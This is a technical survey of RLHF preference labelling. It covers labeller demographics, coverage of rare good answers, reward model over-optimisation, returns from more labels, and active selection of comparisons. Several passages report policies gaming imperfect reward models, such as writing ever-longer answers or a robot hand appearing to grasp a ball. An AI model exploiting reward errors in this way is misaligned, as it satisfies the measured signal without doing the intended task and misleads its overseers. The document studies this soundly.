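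*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to avoid tiring the participants and partly to keep length from swaying their ratings. Each conversation had to run for at least two turns, and many stopped there. Labels like these contain no evidence about what people prefer in a ten-page report or at the fortieth turn of a conversation.

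However, human judgement can make training data broader. InstructGPT's labellers worked on real customers' prompts, about 57% of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, lean towards classification and question answering, which programs can score easily. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred these models' answers no more than about 30% of the time over those of a model trained on only 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations. In this case, relying on automatic scoring narrowed the data more than the effort of human labelling did.

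### Whose preferences the labels record

Developers usually look for labellers with a good education and excellent English, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Users of a chatbot select themselves, as Meta's heart reactions showed. To get a more representative group, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the British and American censuses and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Their participants were born in 75 countries, but they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

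How much this matters depends on what people are judging. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A narrow group of labellers may therefore stand in for other people reasonably well on fluency, but much less well on politics or religion. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular answers.

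A wider group need not be expensive. The 1,500 PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750. They rated 68,371 responses, which works out at about 23 pence per rating, including the time spent on the survey. The short answers helped to keep the price down. But faster judging wouldn't change the remaining skew, which came largely from who was available on the recruitment site and from working only in English.

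### Coverage, and the price of a rare good answer

Coverage is how well the labelled data includes the prompts and outputs that matter for the policy one wants. For a prompt x and a response y, a simple measure is the ratio

π*(y|x) / π_data(y|x)

Here π* is the ideal policy, and π_data is the model that generated the responses people judged. A ratio of 1 means the response is as common in the labelled data as under the ideal policy. A ratio of 1,000 means it is a thousand times rarer in the data, so a high ratio indicates poor coverage. If π_data never produces the response, the ratio is infinite, and people will never judge that response however many of the model's outputs they read.

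*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) averages this ratio over responses from the target policy and calls the result the coverage coefficient. In offline learning, the number of labels a method needs to find the best policy depends on this coefficient. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) explains that theoretical guarantees for offline methods have to assume this kind of quantity is bounded, because people judge responses from one model while the guarantee applies to responses from another.

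Suppose a model answers a difficult legal question well only once in a thousand attempts. A labeller compares two of its answers. The chance that at least one is good is

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002

or one pair in 500. Of 10,000 such pairs, about 20 contain a good answer, and the rest compare two bad ones. A pair of two good answers turns up once in a million, so the labels carry almost no information about which good answer is best.

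This cost grows in proportion to the effort of judging. If labellers earn $15 an hour, 500 comparisons cost about $21 at ten seconds each (83 minutes in total) and $875 at seven minutes each (58 hours). A team judging long answers therefore pays 42 times as much to find a good one, even though good answers are equally rare in both cases.

The ratio is defined for a given prompt, so it doesn't measure gaps in the range of prompts, such as when no labels cover tax law in Portuguese. It also exaggerates the gap in labelled answers, because a reward model can infer the quality of answers that nobody has labelled. For example, labels on bad legal answers might teach it that invented court cases are a fault, and it could then correctly score a good answer unlike any that people had judged.

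### What happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward

To find out how far a reward model can be trusted, researchers need to optimise a policy against it and keep checking the true reward. Doing this with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

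They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the policy itself. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward R, measured from the starting model's average, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

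The number α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty in RLHF.) Under best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows this for two invented values of β, with α set to 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
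| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

Choosing from 150 answers gives the best result with the better proxy. With the worse one, choosing from 150 is no better than taking the first answer, and choosing from 22,000 is much worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

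Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the labellers saw. Random noise in the proxy reward does less harm. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, about half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. This slows progress, but with normally distributed rewards it never makes the true reward fall, so on this account careless labels mostly waste effort.

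With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. Training on the same labels four times did not change the gold reward, but training once on four times as many labels helped substantially.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Human labellers had already seen the same rise and fall in quality in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, so the pattern isn't only an effect of simulated judges.

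Collecting new labels on the updated policy's outputs reduces over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward model training and policy training four times, using simulated labels. Over-optimisation decreased when they trained each reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far, but the gains faded after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

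### Returns from more labels

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the reward depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve, using noisy comparisons. The average gain over the starting model can be at most

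σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to any one prompt.

The last of these, p, is a rough measure of how widely each label applies. With 10,000 comparisons, a p of 0.01 and a large K, the gain can be at most 3.3σ. Collecting a million comparisons raises this limit to 4.5σ, an increase of about 37% for a hundred times as many labels. In this model, making each label relevant to a hundred times as many prompts, by raising p from 0.01 to 1, has the same effect, because the formula contains only the product of p and M.

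The formula also agrees with the legal example. A policy that gives only the rare good answers has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, from the starting model. The labels are the tighter limit until pM reaches about 500, which is how many relevant pairs it takes on average to find one good answer.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to generate M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and trained much smaller reward models on them. The best achievable reward on new prompts grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80%. The pattern held when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so even new prompts brought steeply diminishing returns.

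Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied the training data for the reward model and the policy separately. For the reward model, they used 11,000 maths questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. For the same amount of data, adding questions always worked better than adding solutions per question, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

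More than 200,000 prompts were collected to train the policy. Scores on maths and coding tests rose early in training and then levelled off, even though the reward kept climbing. This shows how soon a policy stops making useful gains from a fixed reward model. It isn't evidence of weak returns from human labels, because the policy's training prompts had none. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model, with the average improvement on reasoning tests falling from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

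In one result from Hou and colleagues that does concern human preferences, a larger reward model produced policies that did better on reasoning tests but worse on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese. They suggest that the larger model had overfitted to noise in the preference labels. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on 20% or 50% of the newly collected prompts instead of a selected 10% also lowered performance, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

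### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks and policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished prompts from real chatbot users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from a change in the test's format alone, rather than from a failure to generalise. In the original, a reward model had to pick the better of two answers, and in the new version it has to pick the best of four. A model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time will beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors are independent.

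The differences between subjects are more informative. The top model chose the right answer 98% of the time when the wrong ones had drifted off the topic, and 97% of the time on safety. It scored 85% on factual accuracy, 78% on maths, and 66% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A hurried person would notice the faults in roughly this order, so the pattern fits the idea that labels record what is easy to see. But some of the tests are also harder than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored 90% on maths but only 62% on precise instructions.

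A reward model may also work well with one policy and badly with another. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Those with at least moderate test scores all produced similarly good policies, provided they were built from the same base model as the policy and their labels covered prompts similar to those used in PPO. When the base model or the prompts differed, the policy did much worse, even if the reward model had a top score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies.

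More specialised labels can improve one task without helping others. When Hou and colleagues gave a reward model labels for each step of a maths solution, it became better at choosing maths answers but not consistently better on science or coding. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained language models to judge outputs in three specialist domains, then tested them on ordinary chat. Joint training on all three domains lowered accuracy from 59.4% for the untrained model to 58.1%. The paper's method, which trains a specialist judge for each domain and combines them, raised it to 61.0%. On creative writing, which method did better depended on whether the test compared two answers or several.

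Some of these failures can come from the way a model computes its reward rather than from the labels. A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, since its reward is a function of the probabilities it assigns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared such models with ordinary reward models trained on the same labels, from the same language model, with the same loss. The DPO models generalised worse, especially when the wording changed.

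### Judges who can't tell which output is better

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels were correct by definition. They acknowledge that real labellers may choose outputs that only appear to do what the labellers want, and give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

Collecting more labels doesn't help when the judges lack the expertise to spot a mistake. Suppose one of two medical answers contains a mistake that only a doctor would notice, and the mistake makes that answer sound more confident, so untrained judges pick the correct answer only 45% of the time. A single label then gives almost no information about which answer is correct. But if a developer collects a thousand labels on that pair, the majority will favour the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time, and the reward model will learn to reward the mistake.

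The effort of labelling limits generality most here, because a non-expert could often find the mistake with enough time and a good reference book. This is also the least directly measured part of the argument, since the robot hand is an anecdote and InstructGPT's labellers worked on tasks that ordinary people could mostly judge.

One response is to let the reward model look up evidence before it judges an answer. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that does this for long, knowledge-heavy answers. Trained on 27,000 examples, it beat other reward models on tests that differed from its training data. The paper credits both the retrieved evidence and the practice on long answers, which suggests that relatively few examples can help a reward model generalise if they cover difficult outputs.

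### Evidence that judgements transfer

The best evidence against a tight limit comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers judged only summaries of Reddit posts during training. On news summaries, their larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Their policy also wrote better news summaries than a model trained on Reddit demonstrations or one that was only pretrained. So some of what the models learned from the Reddit comparisons also applied to news.

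The reward model had learned more than surface features. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, and the reward model only 63%.

A good summary of a news article or a Reddit post is accurate, clear and complete, so transfer between them is fairly easy. Judging a proof or a medical diagnosis requires a different standard, and these results give little reason to expect success on those tasks.

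InstructGPT also did well with labellers who had supplied no training data, which is encouraging. They hadn't taken the original group's screening test, so the result doesn't depend on that selection, but they judged the same sort of prompts. The evidence that the model generalises to code and other languages is even weaker, because Ouyang and colleagues looked at examples of its answers and did not measure how often it succeeded.

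### Does pretraining supply the generality?

One explanation for this transfer is that the model could already summarise news and explain code before it was trained on labels. GPT-3 could do the code and foreign-language tasks that InstructGPT handled, but it needed more careful prompting. On this view, a model learns a wide range of behaviours in pretraining, and labels are needed only to select the useful ones.

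The mathematics of RLHF fits this view. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If good answers have a probability of 0.001 and β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.69 is enough to raise them to about 50% of the output. A few labels can therefore change behaviour a great deal, because they only have to train the reward model to score good answers higher, not teach the model to write them. But if the reward model mistakenly gives the same advantage to an equally rare bad behaviour, training will make that behaviour just as common.

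The reward model also draws on pretraining. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of base model overwhelmingly determined how well a reward model judged maths. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is itself strong at maths, beat Llama-based ones ten times larger. Changing the preference data had no clear effect on maths, though it did affect factuality and safety.

Labels still matter after pretraining. In the news experiment, the pretrained model had been trained on plenty of news but wrote worse summaries than the one tuned on Reddit judgements. However, labels can't select a behaviour that never appears. If the chance of a good legal answer were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, a labeller would need to see about 500 million pairs to find one. The developer would then need a better starting model or an expert's demonstration.

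### How much of the limit comes from effort

If judgements were free and instant but no more accurate, a developer could collect a hundred times as many. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, that would raise the best achievable reward by around a third in the example above. It would also make the one-in-a-thousand legal answer easy to find. So for short outputs that ordinary people can judge, effort is a real constraint but probably not the main one. Such judgements are already cheap, at about 23 pence each in PRISM, and more labels of the same kind add little.

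Even if judgements took no effort to collect, the other causes would largely remain. Labellers would still mostly speak English and come from the same recruitment sites, and the sampling model would still never produce some good answers. A policy optimised too far against the reward model would still exploit its errors, although it could be optimised somewhat further before that happened. Developers can address these problems by recruiting labellers elsewhere, changing the prompts and the model that answers them, and stopping optimisation earlier.

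Effort matters much more for long or expert outputs, because it makes all three shortages worse. A seven-minute judgement costs more, so developers buy fewer judgements and find fewer of the rare good answers for the same money. A judge who stops after seven minutes, when checking the facts would take an hour, may also choose the wrong answer. None of these experiments varied judging time while holding the prompts, labellers and sampling model fixed, so we don't yet know how much each cause contributes. But Hou and colleagues' reward models gained more from new questions than from further solutions to old ones, so a team that can afford only a few hundred expert hours should probably spread them over many different problems.

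## Which comparisons are worth asking a person to make?

A team with only a few hundred expert hours has to decide which outputs the experts should judge. Most projects choose prompts at random and have the model write two responses to each. Active querying instead chooses outputs according to how much a person's answer should teach the model. It works as a loop:

1. The policy writes several responses to each of many prompts, which produces a large pool of unlabelled pairs.
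2. An algorithm estimates how much an answer about each pair would improve the reward model.
3. People judge the pairs with the highest estimates.
4. Training updates the reward model, and often the policy, and the loop starts again.

In each round, *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 prompts and generated three responses to each, giving 3,000 possible pairs. It requested human labels for only 50 of them, so the other 2,950 used only computing time.

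An algorithm can choose the prompts, the responses, or both. The prompt determines the subject, such as tax law or poetry, and the responses determine which difference the person judges, such as accuracy against friendliness. If all the prompts are about poetry, the reward model will learn little about tax law, whichever responses the algorithm chooses.

### Disagreement between reward models

One way to estimate what an answer would teach is to train several reward models on the same labels, each from a different random start. Together they form an ensemble. Where the labels have settled a question, the models tend to agree. Here are the probabilities that three such models might give for a person preferring the first response in each of two pairs:

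| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Pair B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |

The averages are the same, so a developer who looked only at those would think the pairs equally uncertain. But the pairs differ in variance and in expected information, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. By the formula for H(p) in the section on noisy labels, the expected information for pair B is 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.35 bits. This is how much we should learn from the answer about which reward model is right, whereas the earlier figure of 0.36 bits for a paid comparison was how much we learn from a label about which output is better.

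Suppose the three models start with equal chances of being right, and a person picks the first response in pair B. Bayes' rule raises model 3's chance from 33% to 60% and lowers model 1's to 7%. The models' combined probability that a person picks the first response rises from 50% to 71%. The three models made the same prediction for pair A, so neither answer would change their chances or the combined probability.

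Pair A might be two goldfish poems that divide people evenly. More labels would confirm the split without removing it. The uncertainty about pair B is epistemic, because more labels would show which model is right. Some researchers have chosen the pairs with the highest average uncertainty across the individual predictions. That average is 1 bit for A and 0.65 bits for B, so their rule would choose A. As Kaufmann and Weng point out, this measures the randomness in people's answers rather than what the reward model still has to learn. Even so, the rule has often beaten random choice in experiments.

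The variance between reward models' scores has weaknesses too. If no labels cover tax law, three reward models built from the same language model might all prefer the longer answer, so the variance would be low despite the missing labels. The models may also disagree about outputs that the policy would never produce. Labels on those outputs improve the reward model without helping the policy, so Kaufmann and Weng recommend favouring outputs from the current policy.

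### What one answer teaches about a linear reward

Many theoretical papers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ. The features φ are usually numbers from the last layer of a language model, and the weights w are unknown. Write z for the difference between two responses' features. The Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the first response is then p = σ(w · z). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine unknown numbers, is for one answer

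p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in z, including each entry with itself. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

This example uses two features, accuracy and warmth, and assumes the current estimate gives each a weight of 1. The last column shows p(1 − p) times the squared length of z, a single number for the size of the information.

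| Pair | Difference in accuracy and warmth | p | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response is more accurate, the other warmer | 2, −2 | 50% | 2 |
| One response is better in both ways | 2, 2 | 98% | 0.14 |
| Near-duplicates | 0.1, −0.1 | 50% | 0.005 |

Both near-ties have a p of 0.5, but one is 400 times as informative as the other. When a person chooses between an accurate, curt answer and a warm, slightly wrong one, we learn how much accuracy they would give up for warmth. We learn next to nothing from even a careful choice between two almost identical answers. Every reward model in an ensemble gives near-duplicates a probability close to 0.5, so they look like pair A.

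The value of a question also depends on earlier answers. Let H be the sum of the information from all of them, plus a small starting amount. The value of a new pair is then

p(1 − p) · zᵀ H⁻¹ z

If the starting amount is 1 for each feature, the first question that trades accuracy against warmth is worth 2. After seven answers to such questions, an eighth is worth only 0.13, provided the estimated weights haven't changed. The pair in which one response is better in both ways is now the better question. It is still worth 0.14, because the seven answers gave information about the difference between the two weights but not about their sum.

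A selection rule can choose only from responses the policy has written. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a similar measure of coverage while training the policy. It adds a bonus for responses whose feature differences are unlike those in past comparisons, so that the policy doesn't abandon a kind of answer after a few unlucky labels. The bonus could help with good answers that the policy rarely writes.

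### A design for settling near-ties

Reducing uncertainty about every weight can still waste labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start by observing that ranking two responses requires only the sign of the reward gap, not its size. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3, with a margin of error of 2. The true gap is probably between 1 and 5, which would make the first response better. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, so either response could be better. If we choose the pair with the widest margin, we ask a person to compare the first pair, although its order is already clear.

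Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

The score is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. Two near-duplicates with a gap of 0.01 and a margin of 0.02 score only 0.01, so the rule tends to select them later.

The second algorithm plans how to divide labels among all the pairs. It tries to make the worst ratio of uncertainty to gap as small as possible:

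ρ* = smallest possible value, over all divisions λ, of the largest zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (w · z)² among the pairs

Here H(λ) is the average information per label when the labels are divided among the pairs according to λ. The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates the weights, sets aside pairs whose order is clear, and recalculates how to divide the labels among the rest. At the end it asks about all the chosen pairs again, because the proof requires a final data set whose questions were chosen without using its own answers.

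With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting reward model orders every pair correctly. The number of labels it needs (its label complexity) scales as ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus further terms that include the labels used in a warm-up. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee on all such problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ρ* is at most 1 / (8κ) times the matching quantity in that bound, where κ is p(1 − p) at the largest true gap. This factor is about 2.8 if the largest gap is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

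The advantage is greatest when only a few pairs are hard. Imagine 100 pairs that each depend on a different feature, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that spreads labels evenly needs 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels, while the simpler algorithm needs 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

However, the same formula gives 10,000 labels for a single pair with a gap of 0.01, on which people would split 50.25% to 49.75%. A policy loses almost nothing by getting that pair wrong. The design suits a developer who needs the complete ranking, but it wastes labels if the developer mainly wants to avoid bad answers. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in the reward model carry over to the policy.

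They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's public comparisons, training only a linear reward on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. With this rule, the reward predicted held-out choices better than with any of five other rules, including random choice. It also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, though some of the differences could have been due to chance. A rule that looks only for the smallest estimated gap did worse than random choice on an artificial data set in which 40 of the 100 pairs had tiny feature differences, all along the same direction. It concentrated on those pairs and learned little about the other directions.

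### Choosing the prompt as well as the responses

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which choosing prompts at random fails. Suppose that for 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, the same feature determines which response is better, and that for the remaining prompt a second feature also matters. A developer who draws 1,000 prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing that prompt. The reward model can then learn to prefer the worse response to it, even while preferring the better response to every other prompt.

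Das and colleagues measure a policy by its loss of reward on the worst prompt, so a mistake on one prompt in 10,000 counts in full, even though a typical user would never notice it. This measure makes more sense when the rare prompt is about a drug overdose than when it asks for a poem. Their method chooses the prompt and pair of responses with the largest zᵀ H⁻¹ z. For a linear reward, they prove that the worst loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many labels.

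*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) had already treated the problem as a contextual duelling bandit. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the ones it tries. In the duelling version it learns which of two options wins, and the context here is the prompt. For each prompt, the algorithm calculates an upper and a lower estimate of how often the best response would beat a random one. It chooses the prompt with the largest gap between the two, so it would choose a prompt with estimates of 90% and 50% over one with 65% and 60%. It then compares the response with the highest upper estimate against a random response.

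This method also has a guarantee of roughly 1/√T, under stronger assumptions. Comparing a response with a randomly chosen one helps estimate how good it is, but Das and colleagues object that this may waste labels on uninformative comparisons.

To apply the idea to language models, Mehta and colleagues estimated uncertainty by running the policy several times with random parts switched off. With GPT-4o-mini supplying the labels, their method outperformed baselines by over 13% when labels were few. The results were noisy because they could repeat the experiment only a few times. In a test based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they rewarded a blank answer more than a wrong one. On questions the model would have got wrong, their method led to more blanks than choosing comparisons at random, but blanks were rare with both.

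### How many labels these methods save

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes a method that takes prompts as they come and requests a label only when the predicted reward gap between two responses is small. For other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. In theory, a related algorithm needs at most about d²/Δ² labels however long it runs, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap between a best response and a worse one. In experiments, the method's version of DPO used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 across six standard tests, while ordinary DPO used 62,000 labels and averaged 58.66.

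Much of this apparent reduction in labels was possible without selecting which comparisons to label. Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so a developer could have stopped there. When Ji and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels, their method scored no more than 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, so the extra gain seems to come from training on the model's own predictions. Almost all of that gain is on one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests, their method averaged 61.7 and ordinary DPO averaged 62.0.

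William Muldrew and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite rule in 2024. It first picks prompts to which the policy gives highly varied responses, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps. According to Lin and colleagues, this might work at first because an early reward model makes confident mistakes, and correcting one improves the model a lot. Once the large gaps are mostly right, labeling those pairs improves it little. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the rule did well on a Gemma model but worse than random choice on Llama 2.

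ActiveDPO adapts the Fisher-information idea to a policy trained with DPO. It replaces fixed features with the gradient of each response's reward, which describes how a small change to each parameter would alter that reward. A pair scores highly if its two gradients differ in a direction that previously selected pairs haven't covered. The full gradients would be too large to store, so the method computes them for a small set of added parameters and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also scales the gradients to equal magnitude so that response length doesn't give a pair an advantage.

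Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the predicted reward difference can be for a simpler kind of network, and argue that it extends to language models. With the same number of labels, choosing comparisons with ActiveDPO led to higher rewards than choosing them at random or by two other rules, on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But a reward model both supplied the labels and graded the results. The advantage also tended to shrink with larger models and noisier data.

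In another of their experiments, the best of three data sets for one version of Gemma was the worst for another version that was fine-tuned differently. Labels chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for the next.

In 2024, Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues studied only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. Kaufmann and Weng describe double Thompson sampling as the most successful approach in that study. The algorithm draws a plausible reward model at random and picks the response it scores highest, then repeats this with a second draw. People then compare two responses that might each be the best, and spend less time on obviously poor ones.

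| Method | What it asks about | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | The most uncertain prompt, with a promising response against a random one | Worst loss falls roughly as 1/√T | Over 13% better at small budgets, with noisy results |
| Das and colleagues | The prompt and pair with the most uncertain reward gap | Worst loss falls as 1/√T | Better than random choice |
| Ji and colleagues | Pairs with a small predicted gap | About d²/Δ² labels, for a related algorithm | 32,000 labels instead of 62,000 |
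| Muldrew and colleagues | Prompts with varied responses, then the largest predicted gap | None | Mixed in later tests |
| Lin and colleagues | The pair whose gradients differ in the least-covered direction | Limit on the error in the reward difference | Higher reward for the same number of labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | The favourites of two plausible reward models | – | Better reward models, with the policy fixed |

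In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) credit earlier work with two- to fivefold gains but give no breakdown. That work includes methods that change how the policy explores as well as methods that choose comparisons, so the range doesn't show how much choosing comparisons saves by itself. Their own much larger saving, from an experiment at Google DeepMind, also combines choosing comparisons with learning as labels arrive. For choosing comparisons alone, Ji and colleagues' twofold saving is easy to trace, and most of it comes from stopping early.

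### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by Muldrew and colleagues' rule. The experiments trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, and several reward models and versions of GPT-5 judged the tuned policies. Choosing pairs by that rule did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the tuned policy, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

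The exception was Gemma-2B, a fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless, choosing comparisons at random sometimes made the whole model collapse. With one judge, random choice lowered its accuracy on general tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with enormous variation between runs, while the active rule hardly changed it. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the active rule preserved more of each model's general ability, but models trained with random choice won more comparisons.

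This is good evidence against one rule but weaker evidence against active querying in general. Oh and colleagues tested no rule based on near-ties, ensembles or gradients, and the rule they did test had already failed on Llama 2. But Kaufmann and Weng cite early work from 2017 and 2018, including Christiano and colleagues' experiments with robots and games, in which random choice was also competitive with choosing by uncertainty. Across the studies they survey, choosing by uncertainty usually does better, and they consider it an open question which rule suits which task.

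The share of useful pairs in the pool may explain some of this variation. Suppose all useful pairs are equally informative and the rest provide no information. If one pair in ten is useful, a perfect selection rule needs a tenth as many labels as random selection. If nine in ten are useful, it saves only 10%. Oh and colleagues suspect that pairs of the current policy's responses are already mostly useful. On this view, active querying helps most where useful pairs are scarce, as with rare prompts or good answers that the policy seldom produces.

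### Fewer labels may not mean fewer hours

All of these savings are measured in labels, but harder comparisons can take longer, which may cancel out the saving in paid time. Ji and colleagues' method used 52% as many labels as ordinary DPO, so it would save no labour if each chosen pair took 1.94 times as long to label. Their experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because the labels came from an existing data set. Mehta, Lin, Oh and their colleagues used models as labellers, so their results don't show how long people would take either.

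People also answer harder questions less reliably. If a person marks the wrong response one time in ten when judging pair B, the pair's expected information falls from 0.35 bits to 0.21. The gap between easy and hard texts in the annotation study described earlier suggests the loss could be much greater.

Informative questions needn't be hard, though. Ideally, a person can answer the question but the reward model can't predict the answer. In pair B, models 1 and 3 both predict a clear preference but disagree about which response people prefer. If either is right, a person should find the choice fairly easy. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for another pair, C. All of them predict that people will struggle to choose, and the expected information is just 0.02 bits. Kaufmann and Weng cite work showing that choosing questions by expected information tends to produce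 easier ones for this reason.

This doesn't remove the cost of reading. Two long medical answers may differ greatly in quality and still take an hour to check. A developer could therefore divide the expected information by the expected time. A seven-minute legal comparison worth 0.3 bits yields about 2.6 bits an hour, while a one-minute comparison worth 0.1 bits yields 6. (The "query cost" that Kaufmann and Weng discuss is different. It refers to the time an algorithm takes to produce a question while a person waits.)

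Choosing among all comparisons by how much the model learns per minute of labeling would again favor short, familiar outputs and recreate the narrow coverage described in the previous section. It would be safer to set aside a fixed number of hours for legal work first, then choose the legal comparisons from which the model learns most per minute.

Allowing ties could speed up the slowest decisions, because a person who has read both responses and sees little difference can say so and move on. Ties are also informative. A single forced choice on pair B leaves model 2's chance of being right at exactly 33%, whichever response the person picks, because that model gave each response a 0.5 probability of being chosen. An answer of "about the same" would raise that chance. A tie option worked well in Pick-a-Pic, but tired labellers might use one to avoid reading.

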